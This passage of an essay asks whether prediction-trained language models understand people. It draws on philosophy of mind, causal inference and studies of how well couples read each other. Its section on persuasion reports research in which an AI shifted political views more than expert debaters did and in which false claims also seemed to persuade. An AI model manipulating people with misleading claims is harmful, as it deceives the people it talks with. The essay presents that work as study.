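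Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence simply *is* the ability to reply sensibly, then no conceivable thing, however large, could have the ability without the intelligence. This is a good answer to a definition, and Shieber accepts it as such, but it is a much weaker reason to suspect that an actual machine works like the table. Shieber shows that behaviour can be evidence against that suspicion. A judge who picks conversations at random from all the possible ones will soon catch a machine that has stored only some of them. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of replying sensibly in at least three quarters of 1,000 random ones would be about one in 10²⁷. And a machine that can handle half of all possible one-minute conversations cannot be relying on a table.

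### What a smaller table has to contain

Defenders of prediction can reply to Block by pointing to the size limit. Any accurate predictor small enough to exist must compress the information it stores, which requires finding structure in that information.

In an example from McDermott, the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine what the name was. The full table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, identical except for the name. A programmer can merge these branches by storing the name in a labelled slot and printing its contents when the question comes. The merged table is smaller and now contains something that stands for the judge's name. McDermott rules out this trick, though, because a table with slots is no longer the exhaustive list that Block described. He argues that nobody could shrink the table to a realistic size without solving the research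 problems of grammar, meaning and how conversations move between topics.

Language models are also far too small to store all the text they are trained on. The blogger jacktlab notes in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"* that a small version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion weights, or parameters, but was trained on 15 trillion tokens. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a parameter can hold by training models on random data. Such data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same holds for Llama 3, the small version can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens of training text, so it can memorise some passages but nowhere near all of them. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise their training text until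 they are full and only then begin to generalise, as we would expect if the compression reply is right.

The mathematics behind the reply goes back to Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s. If a sender and a receiver both run the same predictive model, the sender only has to transmit what the model failed to predict. A word to which the model gave a probability of p takes about −log₂ p bits to send, which is the training penalty in different units. Learning to predict text and learning to compress it are therefore the same task, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) used language models as compressors.

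But this bit count leaves out the size of the model. If the sender and receiver both had a perfect table of Bertha's replies, they could transmit her side of a conversation in no bits, even though the table captures no pattern. A low bit count is evidence of structure only if the predictor is also small. Freeborn's compression test already includes this requirement. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) says that the known mathematical results relate prediction and compression in an idealised setting and do not yet give guarantees for actual large language models.

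The AI researcher Nando de Freitas (2026), in *Understanding as compressed representation*, writes that next-token prediction forces a model to build compressed representations of the structure behind the text, and that Sutskever is right to call this understanding. But "structure" is a broad term. A zip program shrinks Bertha's letters by replacing repeated strings of characters with pointers to earlier copies. It picks up her favourite phrases, which are a real pattern in her writing, but nothing about why she uses them.

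Better compression doesn't necessarily produce human concepts either. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared more than forty language models with people's judgments of 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models largely agreed with people about which items belong together. They were worse at matching people's judgments of how typical an item is of its category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the study's measure, the models' categories were more efficiently compressed than the human ones. Categorizing items is very different from knowing a friend, but the result shows that a system can compress well and still miss distinctions that matter to people.

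Suppose Bertha turns down every invitation for a Thursday. A predictor might store the rule "never on Thursdays". Her nephew knows that she spends Thursdays visiting her sister in a hospital that allows visitors only on that day. The rule and the nephew's explanation both fit all her past replies, and the rule is shorter. If the hospital changes its visiting day to Tuesday, the nephew will expect her to be free on Thursdays, but the predictor will still predict a refusal. A compact predictor that had to be right in every possible conversation, including those about the change, couldn't rely on the weekday alone. But training only requires a model to do well on the text it is given. Experiments are needed to find out how far trained models get beyond rules like "never on Thursdays".

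### The physicist's prediction

Dennett pressed the size objection on Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the ability to respond sensibly without the explosion in size that makes the table impossible. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what goes on inside the system. He also sketched a predictor that meets the condition. A computer starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including the ones in your typing fingers. It can go on for years because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thinks that when such a machine imitates you doing philosophy, it isn't doing philosophy, though he admits he hasn't fully argued the point.

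Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagines predictors of nearly the same kind. To explain what it is to have beliefs, he starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it is designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has experienced, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do what serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

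The brother of the woman who gave up dairy does this when someone offers her a leather jacket. He assumes she can see it is leather, knows she doesn't want animals to suffer, and predicts she will turn it down. If he learned that she thought it was imitation leather, he would change his prediction.

Robert Nozick raised an objection to this theory. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict all human behaviour particle by particle. They don't need the intentional stance to predict people, any more than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. So perhaps beliefs exist only from the point of view of observers who aren't clever enough to predict behaviour without them.

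Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and so could countless other people, with the same effect on the market. Dennett compares Martians who don't see this to someone who hasn't noticed that many different devices could serve as the spark plug in an engine. However the order is placed, somebody wants the shares and believes that this is a way to get them, and particle positions don't show that common feature.

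He then has a Martian compete with a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and both hear her ask her husband whether he is coming home early with the boss and tell him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

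Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. A Martian who bets against a human being is already treating that human as someone with beliefs, so the Martians can't lack the concept. At most they fail to apply it to people. A more serious difficulty is that the Martians may seem to lack only a convenient shorthand, since they could rerun their calculations with any change they liked. They could move the broker's fingers differently, for example, and find that the shares still change hands. But if someone asked what would have stopped the broker from buying, they could test one rearrangement of particles after another without being able to pick out the ones in which he believes that the price is about to fall. The example thus separates how accurate a predictor is from the terms it uses to make its predictions.

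The intentional stance is also much less precise than physics. Dennett says it can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may well predict that the politician will side with the unions. A language model can improve its training score by learning a politician's favorite phrases, while a friend who knows exactly what the politician's positions are may do badly at guessing the words.

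A language model couldn't predict people in the Martians' way, because text doesn't record where anyone's particles are. It may also have good reason to use the intentional stance. *Efficient parrots need "understanding"* argues this with another of Dennett's thought experiments, in which one box sends another English statements encoded as long strings of bits. The second box checks each statement against its own store of facts, then turns on a red light if it is true and a green light if it is false. No pattern in the circuits explains which light comes on. Suppose Al can predict the light for new strings 95% of the time. It is far more likely that he has worked out what the strings mean than that he is tracing millions of circuits in his head. jacktlab draws the same conclusion about language models that predict well in new situations, while granting that they could have found only statistical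 regularities. The inference is strong for the boxes because there is no easy alternative to reading the messages, but there is often an easy way to predict people without understanding them, as the barista's success shows.

The fact that a language model calculates probabilities at the lowest level doesn't support the critics' case. In 2021 Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", arguing that they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, replies that at the same level of description, people are systems for firing neurons. Almost everybody agrees that the neurons produce meaning, so an accurate account of the low-level process doesn't show that there is nothing more to find.

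### Having beliefs and understanding someone who has them

Dennett's theory is about the person whose behaviour someone predicts. He says that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe it as wanting to stay where it is, but that description predicts nothing people didn't already know. On this theory, Bertha has beliefs even if nobody ever tries to understand her, but the theory doesn't imply that everyone who can predict her understands her.

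To turn this into a theory of understanding, we have to add conditions on the predictor. It must itself represent Bertha's beliefs and wants, and work out its predictions from them. These must also be the beliefs and wants she actually has. Dennett's rules start with what any rational agent in her position ought to believe and want, and he says false beliefs and unusual desires need a special story. Her nephew knows some of those stories, but a predictor that knew only the general rules would understand people in general better than it understood her.

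The argument also needs the claim that understanding a person consists in grasping this pattern. Dennett argues only that someone who misses the pattern has missed something real. Critics who think understanding requires sharing a person's feelings could accept everything he says about the Martians and still reject this added claim.

But the theory does not require knowing how the brain produces behaviour. Dennett distinguishes between having a strategy that works and knowing why it works, and he says nobody yet has a good answer to the harder part of the question of why it works on people. So Bertha's nephew can meet all these conditions without knowing anything about neurons.

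These conditions differ from Dennett's own test, though the two are easy to confuse when the predictor is a language model. If people can predict a chatbot by treating it as an agent with beliefs, that counts towards its having beliefs, but it doesn't show that the chatbot represents anyone else's. Similarly, we can predict Dennett's thermostat by saying it believes the room is too cold, but it has no beliefs about what the people in the room want.

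## Aspirin and knowing that A causes B without knowing why

Bertha's nephew can know what she wants without knowing how her brain works. Doctors were in a similar position with aspirin for decades. The German company Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors soon knew it relieved pain and brought down fevers, but nobody knew how. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which make nerves more sensitive to pain, among other things.

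Without Vane's discovery, doctors could still choose a dose of aspirin, learn which complaints it helped, and expect it to reduce a patient's pain. But they couldn't easily predict what it would do where nobody had tried it yet. They knew that it could upset the stomach and that some patients bled more, but these effects seemed unrelated. Vane's work connected them, because some prostaglandins protect the stomach lining and a closely related substance makes blood platelets clump. It also gave researchers a good reason to test whether small doses of aspirin prevent the clots that cause heart attacks.

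By 1950, Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, was giving aspirin to men he thought at risk of a heart attack, without knowing the mechanism. He got the idea after noticing heavy bleeding in patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils out. Even knowing the mechanism did not tell researchers everything about aspirin's effects. In the 1980s, studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections, and it is still unclear how aspirin contributes to it.

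Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for answers that people put to use before they can explain them. He thinks this debt is often worth taking on, since it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. The problems come later, when circumstances are unusual or several unexplained answers interact. If nobody knows how a hundred drugs work, the only way to find out which pairs are dangerous is to test all 4,950 of them. Zittrain argues that machine learning now creates the same kind of debt in many other fields.

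His comparison leaves out a difference that matters for predicting people. Drug researchers give a substance to some patients and not to others, so they can know that it works without knowing how. If a program has learned only from records of what happened, its predictions may not even show that one thing causes another.

### Four grades of knowledge

People who take aspirin have more headaches than people who don't. This correlation could help someone guess from a shopping basket who has a headache. Someone who knows that taking aspirin relieves headaches knows a cause, and someone who can also describe what happens to the prostaglandins knows a mechanism. People also have reasons for what they do. A woman may have taken the tablet because she had a speech to give and thought it would help. That reason is a fact about how she saw things, and no description of aspirin includes it.

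The philosopher James Woodward's influential account of causation requires no mechanism. Roughly, A causes B if some possible intervention on A would change B, provided the intervention doesn't affect B by any other route. If a doctor hands over a tablet with reassuring words, the words might relieve the pain, which is why trials give some patients a dummy tablet. By this standard, doctors in 1900 had causal knowledge about aspirin. According to Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) in *Machine understanding*, Woodward also explains understanding in these terms, as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, Vane understood aspirin better than Bayer's chemists because he could answer more of these questions.

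The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about how x and y are related into three levels. The first is observation, or how likely y is when we see x, written P(y | x). The second is intervention, or how likely y is if we make x happen, written P(y | do(x)). The third is counterfactual, or what would have happened if something had been different, given what actually happened. For example, a patient whose headache went away after taking aspirin might wonder whether it would have gone away without it.

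### Dana's curt messages

Suppose Dana writes curtly to her friend Theo on half of all days. They have a standing dinner plan, and she cancels it on 80% of the days when she is curt and on 20% of the others. Two models fit this record:

- In model 1, the stress model, stress produces both. Dana is stressed on half of all days, she is curt exactly when she is stressed, and stress raises her chance of cancelling from 20% to 80%.
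- In model 2, the tone model, writing curtly itself leads her to cancel, and raises the chance by the same amount.

The two models predict equally well on her messages. On the penalty used to train language models, each has an average penalty of 0.50 for predicting whether she cancels, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that ignores her tone. No number of additional messages of the same kind will distinguish between the two models.

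Now suppose Theo tosses a coin each morning and, if it comes up heads, gets Dana to keep her messages to four words that day. On heads days, her tone no longer depends on her stress. If the stress model is true, half of these days are stressful, so the chance that she cancels is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. If the tone model is true, it is 80%. After twenty heads days, Theo should have seen about ten cancelled dinners under the stress model and about sixteen under the tone model.

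| Question | Stress model | Tone model |
|---|---|---|
| Dana has written curtly. Will she cancel? | 80% | 80% |
| Theo makes her write curtly. Will she cancel? | 50% | 80% |
| She wrote curtly and cancelled. Would she have cancelled if she had written warmly? | Certainly | Somewhere from 0% to 25% |

For the last row, her tone makes no difference in the stress model, so she would have cancelled anyway. In the tone model, she cancels on 20% of the days when she writes warmly. There may be days when she would cancel whatever her tone, for example because the babysitter is ill, but they can't exceed 20% of all days. They therefore account for at most a quarter of the cancellations that follow a curt message. The model doesn't determine whether there are any such days, so even someone who knows exactly how her tone affects her plans can't give a precise answer about yesterday.

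So a simulated Dana could reproduce every pattern in the real Dana's messages and still give the wrong answer about Theo's experiment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) applies this point to language models that simulate participants in social science experiments.

Suppose Theo has used his coin to establish that the tone model is true. He still doesn't know whether an apology would help. Perhaps he answers curt messages coldly, and Dana concludes that he doesn't want to see her. In that case an apology might save the dinner. Or perhaps the plan falls through because her four-word messages never settle a time and place. Then an apology would do nothing, and Theo should book a table for seven o'clock. Both explanations predict 80% when he makes her write curtly, so he can't tell which is right from the experiment that established the cause.

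Whether an apology would help is a question about an intervention. So on Woodward's account, knowing why A causes B is just further causal knowledge, about the steps between A and B. This makes the second premise of the critics' argument, that understanding a person requires grasping what makes her act, easier to test. A predictor that could answer only from Dana's record would lack that grasp, while one that could also predict the effects of the coin, the apology and the booked table would have much of it.

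### Learning causes from text

The first premise is that next-word prediction yields only correlations. A theorem about Pearl's three levels, by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, seems to support it. The theorem implies that observations, however numerous, almost never settle questions about interventions unless one adds causal assumptions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) rejects the idea that language models are causal, but points out a "loop hole", which is that the observations may be sentences that state the causal assumptions.

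Zečević and colleagues use the example of altitude and temperature. A researcher can collect measurements from many cities and mountains and, with suitable assumptions, infer that altitude affects temperature. A language model can get the same result from Wikipedia by learning a pattern among words that describe the causal relation. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting a causal fact this way, as a parrot would. It is sometimes wrong because people also write down false causal claims. In their view, "understanding" means learning from the measurements, which a model that only reads the article hasn't done.

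The loophole weakens the first premise more than the parrot objection supports it. If sentences report causes, a system can acquire causal information by learning correlations among sentences. And if reading gave no understanding, hardly anybody who takes aspirin would understand what it does, since few of them have run a trial. The philosopher Michael Strevens discusses the same problem in Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, using the example of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He considers the complaint that Watson's expertise is parasitic on what people have written, and answers that most of what we know comes from others too. His own objection is that Watson detects only statistical associations and never grasps why its predictions come true. That was fair given how he took Watson to work, but whether it applies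 to a language model of 2026 depends on what the model can do with the causal facts it has read.

Text about people contains many reports of interventions. Advice columns describe what happened when somebody apologised, diaries record what a mother said and how her son took it, and journals publish trials of therapies and reminder letters. These reports are a biased sample, because people are more likely to write about an apology that had a striking effect. They are also mostly about people other than Dana. A model may learn from them that stress usually explains curtness better than curtness explains cancelled dinners, but its training text may contain nothing that shows whether Dana is an exception.

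Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argue that reading about other people's actions is a poor substitute for acting and having something at stake in the result. The blog post *Prediction, Understanding, and the Discomfort Beneath the AI Debate* summarises their 2024 paper, but its own view is that human understanding, too, is nothing more than very good prediction. Dana's case shows that "good prediction" must then include predicting what would follow if somebody did something, because two people can predict the same record equally well when only one of them knows what the coin would do.

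### When success requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system must have learned what causes what if it chooses well often enough, even after somebody has interfered with its surroundings. The theorem is about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal.

Theo can be the agent. Each morning, before Dana has written, he decides whether to buy food for two. Suppose shopping is worthwhile if the chance that Dana will cancel is below 60%. On ordinary days the chance is 50%, so he should shop whichever model is true. One morning a mutual friend tells him that she will make Dana write curtly that day. He should then shop only if the stress model is true, rather than the tone model.

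The friend can learn more by using a weighted coin. She tells Theo that she will make Dana write curtly with probability p and warmly otherwise. In the tone model, the chance of a cancellation is then 0.2 + 0.6p, so Theo should stop shopping once p exceeds two thirds. In the stress model, the chance stays at 50%, so he should shop whatever p is. If Theo always chooses correctly, the friend can tell from his choices which model is true, even if he has never thought about it in those terms.

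Richens and Everitt extend this to any number of variables. If an agent chooses optimally after every change of this kind, to any of the variables and in any mixture, its choices determine the complete causal diagram of what affects its success, including all the probabilities. If it chooses nearly optimally, its choices determine an approximate diagram. When the agent's shortfall is small, the errors in that diagram grow in proportion to it. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment. To make good decisions there from the first day, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

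The proof assumes that the agent knows what has been changed, that its decision doesn't affect the variables in question (as Theo's shopping doesn't affect Dana's plans), and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The theorem also leaves out a few finely tuned environments in which some causes make no difference to the agent's expected success.

None of this directly covers a language model trained only to predict text. The theorem assumes success under interventions, whereas the training penalty measures success on text as people happened to write it. A perfect predictor of Dana's messages could still choose badly every morning that somebody interferes. Richens and Everitt also note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Their result is more useful for designing tests, because it implies that success under a wide enough range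 of known changes would prove causal knowledge, whatever the system was trained to do.

A successor, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaces changes in the environment with changes in the goal. It considers agents that can carry out goals with up to n steps and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Such an agent's choices determine, for each state of the environment and each action, the probability P of each next state, with an error of at most

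√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error is at most 0.1 for an event with a probability of 50% and a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is only asked to bring about immediate results, nothing about these probabilities can be learned from its choices, even if they are perfect.

The negative result concerns agents that output only a choice. A language model outputs probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a next-word predictor needs no model of the world, even though it always aims at the next word. But these are probabilities of words, and they leave open what the model knows about the events the words describe. Chatbots that carry out long tasks are closer to the agents covered by the positive result. That theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, though, and Theo can't see Dana's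 stress. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent knows how simultaneous events affect each other. An agent could reach all its goals without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X within a single step, while the 2024 theorem does guarantee that knowledge.

### Forecasting trials, repairing greenhouses and imagining history

Testing models on unpublished trials is one way to check whether they merely recite results. In 2025, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* reported earlier findings that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in social science experiments, including unpublished ones. Other researchers had found blind spots involving gender, ethnicity or social norms.

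In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave newer models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked how large the effects would be. She used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all were randomised, so the reported results were effects of interventions. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ on the outcome). Small errors are easier to achieve because many effects in economics are small, but guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a larger median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that guess and 0.040 for always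 forecasting no effect.

A model that can do this has causal knowledge about people by Woodward's standard, and it got most of that knowledge from text. It may have reasoned from similar trials it had read about, but an economist would do the same. The forecasts don't show whether the model knows why a treatment works. They also concern averages over many people, and a model could predict an average accurately while knowing nothing about Dana.

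Models do much less well when they have to discover a cause themselves. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) simulated greenhouses, hospital wards, data centres and other systems whose output had dropped. A model had 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The names and units were realistic, but the simulation assigned the causal roles at random, so having read a lot about greenhouses helped a model little. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful of twelve models, recommended a working repair in 53% of cases, and in 43% of cases it also gave a correct account of the causes. On separate, simpler questions that specified what to compare, nine of 17 models could score at least 96%.

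Across all the models, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct causal account. The other 45% resemble aspirin before 1971, except that the models often gave a wrong explanation, whereas doctors had none. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as Astra, and it couldn't explain the causes well either. So correlation followed by experiment can produce many working repairs without much understanding. Some of Astra's failures came from seeing only its latest result and its own notes, as the models normally did. When Chen and colleagues let Astra see the whole history, its score for repair and explanation together rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

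Pearl's counterfactual level is harder to test on social questions, because nobody knows the right answers. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. A language model, GPT-5.4, scored how clearly each answer linked causes to consequences and how well it covered the mechanisms that mattered. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.62 out of 100. Its score for causal links was 73 on science and technology but only 57 on history and society, and the other five models showed a similar gap. The score for causal links reflects whether an answer states each link plainly, not whether the link is true, so the results are better evidence of how coherently models explain than of whether they know what a world without smartphones would be like.

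### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is an intervention on a person, and a persuader who reliably succeeds knows something about what changes minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a political issue by text with an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved their agreement by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved it by about 8 points, although they had helped to choose the issues and had prepared for hours. In another experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, again compared with a neutral chat.

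Part of the causal knowledge came from the researchers, who had told the AI to rely on providing information because earlier experiments had shown that this works best. The AI still had to choose facts and respond to objections, and it did so faster than any human could. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

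Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. An unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75% of the variation, so false claims seem to persuade too.

Nobody knows why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities that their data can't separate: each claim may add a little, more claims may make it likelier that one of them suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. These differ as Theo's two stories about the apology do. If what matters is finding a claim that suits the listener, somebody who knew the listener well could pick that claim and leave out the other 36. If people are responding to the length of the list, knowing the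 listener would help much less. The persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't show how much knowing the listener would help.

Success at tailoring messages to individuals would be better evidence that a model understands what persuades a particular person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting findings on this. One group found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg and others found only small benefits from personalisation. For now, AI persuasion resembles aspirin before Vane explained how it works. It is effective at least for a while, though an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later. Neither the model's success nor the researchers' data show why it works.

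### Understanding through reasons

Some philosophers think that focusing on interventions misses what is special about understanding people. In the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Dilthey argued that we explain nature but understand the life of the mind. *Verstehen*, the German word for understanding, came to mean grasping an action from the point of view of the person who performs it. The sociologist Max Weber thought that an account of an action should make sense of it and also be supported by evidence that the motive actually caused it.

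The philosopher Stephen Grimm, who co-wrote *Machine understanding*, has argued that knowing what a person's action depends on may not be enough to understand it. One may also have to see her goal as worth wanting. Olivia Bailey describes a related achievement, humane understanding, which is appreciating through empathy, as if from the inside, how another person's emotion makes sense in her situation. Bailey thinks that people want this from each other for its own sake, and that a correct explanation of what set off the emotion can't replace it.

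Imagine that Theo and his sister both know that Dana cancels because a cold reply makes her think she is unwelcome. His sister finds this childish and has learned to send a quick apology. Theo remembers the two years when Dana's old friends dropped her without a word, and can see how a cold reply might look to her. The siblings make the same predictions and know the same remedy. On Bailey's view, only Theo has humane understanding of Dana.

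If the second premise of the critics' argument requires this, no test of prediction or causal knowledge will show that a language model meets the requirement. But then the argument no longer has much to do with correlation. A system could know every cause and mechanism behind Dana's behaviour and still not meet the requirement, and the same is true of a perceptive colleague who doesn't care for her.

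Reasons don't replace causes either. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Dana may have both a deadline and hurt feelings on the day she cancels, and either would make sense of what she did. To find out which one made her cancel, Theo has to know whether she would have come if the deadline had been a week later, which is one of Pearl's counterfactuals. Language models are very good at producing reasons that would make sense of an action, so a plausible reason from a model, like one from a friend, is weak evidence that it is the right one.

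People also tend to overestimate how much they can explain. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for what they already know.

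They didn't ask anyone to explain a friend's behavior, and the illusion was absent when people rated how well they knew the plots of films. Explaining why Dana cancelled is more like explaining a plot than explaining how a lock works. But a film is made so that its audience can follow why the characters act, while Theo has to infer Dana's reasons from what she does and what she tells him, and she may be mistaken about them herself. So his confidence that he knows why she cancels is weak evidence that he does.

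## How well spouses and friends know each other

The fourth premise is that people who know someone understand what makes that person speak and act. Psychologists have tested for decades what couples, friends and roommates know about each other, and most of those people did worse than they expected. Critics of language models rarely defend the premise because it seems so obvious.

### "It's getting hot in here"

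A wife who says "It's getting hot in here" may want her husband to open a window, or she may be flirting. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested whether spouses are better than strangers at telling which meaning is intended. The 24 couples in the study had been married for 14 years on average. Two couples at a time sat in a circle, facing away from one another. One person read out ten ambiguous phrases and tried to convey, by voice alone, the meaning that the researchers had marked for each. "What have you been up to?" could express irritation at someone's lateness, friendly interest, suspicion of an affair, or a playful guess about a surprise party. Each of the three listeners chose from four meanings, so guessing would get 2.5 out of ten right on average.

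Spouses and strangers all did better than guessing, with no reliable difference between them. Speakers were more confident that their spouse had understood them (6.3 out of 10) than that the strangers had (5.0), and the listeners' ratings showed a similar gap. Confidence did not correlate with accuracy.

The experiment had only twelve sessions, so it could have missed a modest advantage for spouses. In a version with 30 pairs of students who knew each other well, friends did slightly better than strangers, but the difference was not statistically significant. A bigger limitation is that the researchers picked the meanings. When Ruth texted "order me a double", Sam understood her because he knew that she had lost her job, which made it more likely than usual that she wanted whisky. In the experiment, all four meanings were equally likely whoever was speaking, so a husband could not use what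 he knew about his wife's life, only his familiarity with her voice. That familiarity helped less than couples think, but we can conclude little from this about whether he knows her reasons.

Another of the group's experiments suggests that closeness can make people more likely to misunderstand each other. Students moved objects around a grid, following instructions from someone who couldn't see all of the objects. When told to "move the mouse", a student should have moved the computer mouse that both people could see, not the toy mouse that only the student could see. Students wrongly moved the hidden object in 24% of trials when a friend gave the instructions, and in 15% when a stranger did. Savitsky and colleagues think that people keep checking what a stranger can see, but assume that a friend sees the same things they do.

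### Guessing thoughts from a videotape

The psychologist William Ickes developed a more natural test of what he called empathic accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes this as how accurately people infer the specific content of someone's passing thoughts and feelings, whatever process they use.

In a typical experiment, a hidden camera films two people for a few minutes while they wait together in a room. Each then watches the tape alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Then each watches the tape again, pausing where the other person had stopped it, and guesses what that person was thinking. Independent raters give each guess two points if it has essentially the same content as the real thought, one if similar, and none if different. Ickes has put the average score at about 20% of the available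 points for strangers and up to 35% for close friends and married couples. Hardly anyone gets above 60%.

Knowing someone helps in judging what they are thinking. When Ickes's group compared male friends with male strangers, the friends were more accurate, mainly because they knew about each other's lives. They did especially well when the thought concerned events at another place or time. Thomas and Fletcher (2003), in *Mind-reading accuracy in intimate relationships*, had partners, friends and strangers judge members of 50 dating couples, and the judges who knew the person better were more accurate.

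People can also use this knowledge when they can't see each other. Rauers, Blanke and Riediger (2013), in *Everyday Empathic Accuracy in Younger and Older Couples*, asked couples during their daily lives how they felt and how they thought their partner felt. Younger people judged their partner's feelings better than older people did when the couple were together, but the two age groups did equally well when the partners were apart and had only their knowledge of each other to go on.

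Of the couple studies, these best support premise 4 because they test how well someone knows what another person is thinking in a real situation. But even friends and spouses earn only about a third of the possible points.

### More confident, not more accurate

Getting to know someone better can make people surer of things they haven't learned about that person. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, give the example of someone who learns that a partner donates to charity and goes to church regularly. This may make them more confident that the partner has had few lovers, even if neither fact is related to how many lovers the partner has had.

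Swann and Gill studied 57 young couples who had been dating for a year and a half on average. One member of each couple answered questionnaires, and the other tried to predict the answers. On a list of 37 activities, such as going to a bar or playing board games, the predictors thought they had got an average of 21.8 answers exactly right, but they had got 10.8, or 29%, which is about twice what they would have got by chance. Deeper involvement in the relationship made people more confident on all four questionnaires, and a longer relationship did so on one, but neither reliably made them more accurate.

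Part of their accuracy came from knowing about people in general. To estimate how much, Swann and Gill compared each set of predictions with the answers of a randomly chosen person of the same sex as the partner. The table gives the average agreement across the items of each questionnaire, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Subject of the questionnaire | Agreement with the partner's answers | Agreement with a random person's answers |
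|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Self-esteem | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Abilities and looks | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Enjoyment of activities | 0.57 | 0.28 |

People predicted a stranger's answers to the self-esteem questionnaire almost as well as their partner's. Their predictions on the other questionnaires clearly reflected knowledge of their partner in particular.

Perhaps the longer-lasting couples were confident only because less confident couples had split up. Swann and Gill therefore followed 40 college roommates who hadn't known each other before. Over six weeks, the roommates' average confidence in their predictions rose from 63% to 70%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

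*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. Across 25 experiments, it found no consistent evidence that doing so makes people more accurate. The last experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. A third group first spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

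| What the predictor did first | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers the predictor believed were right |
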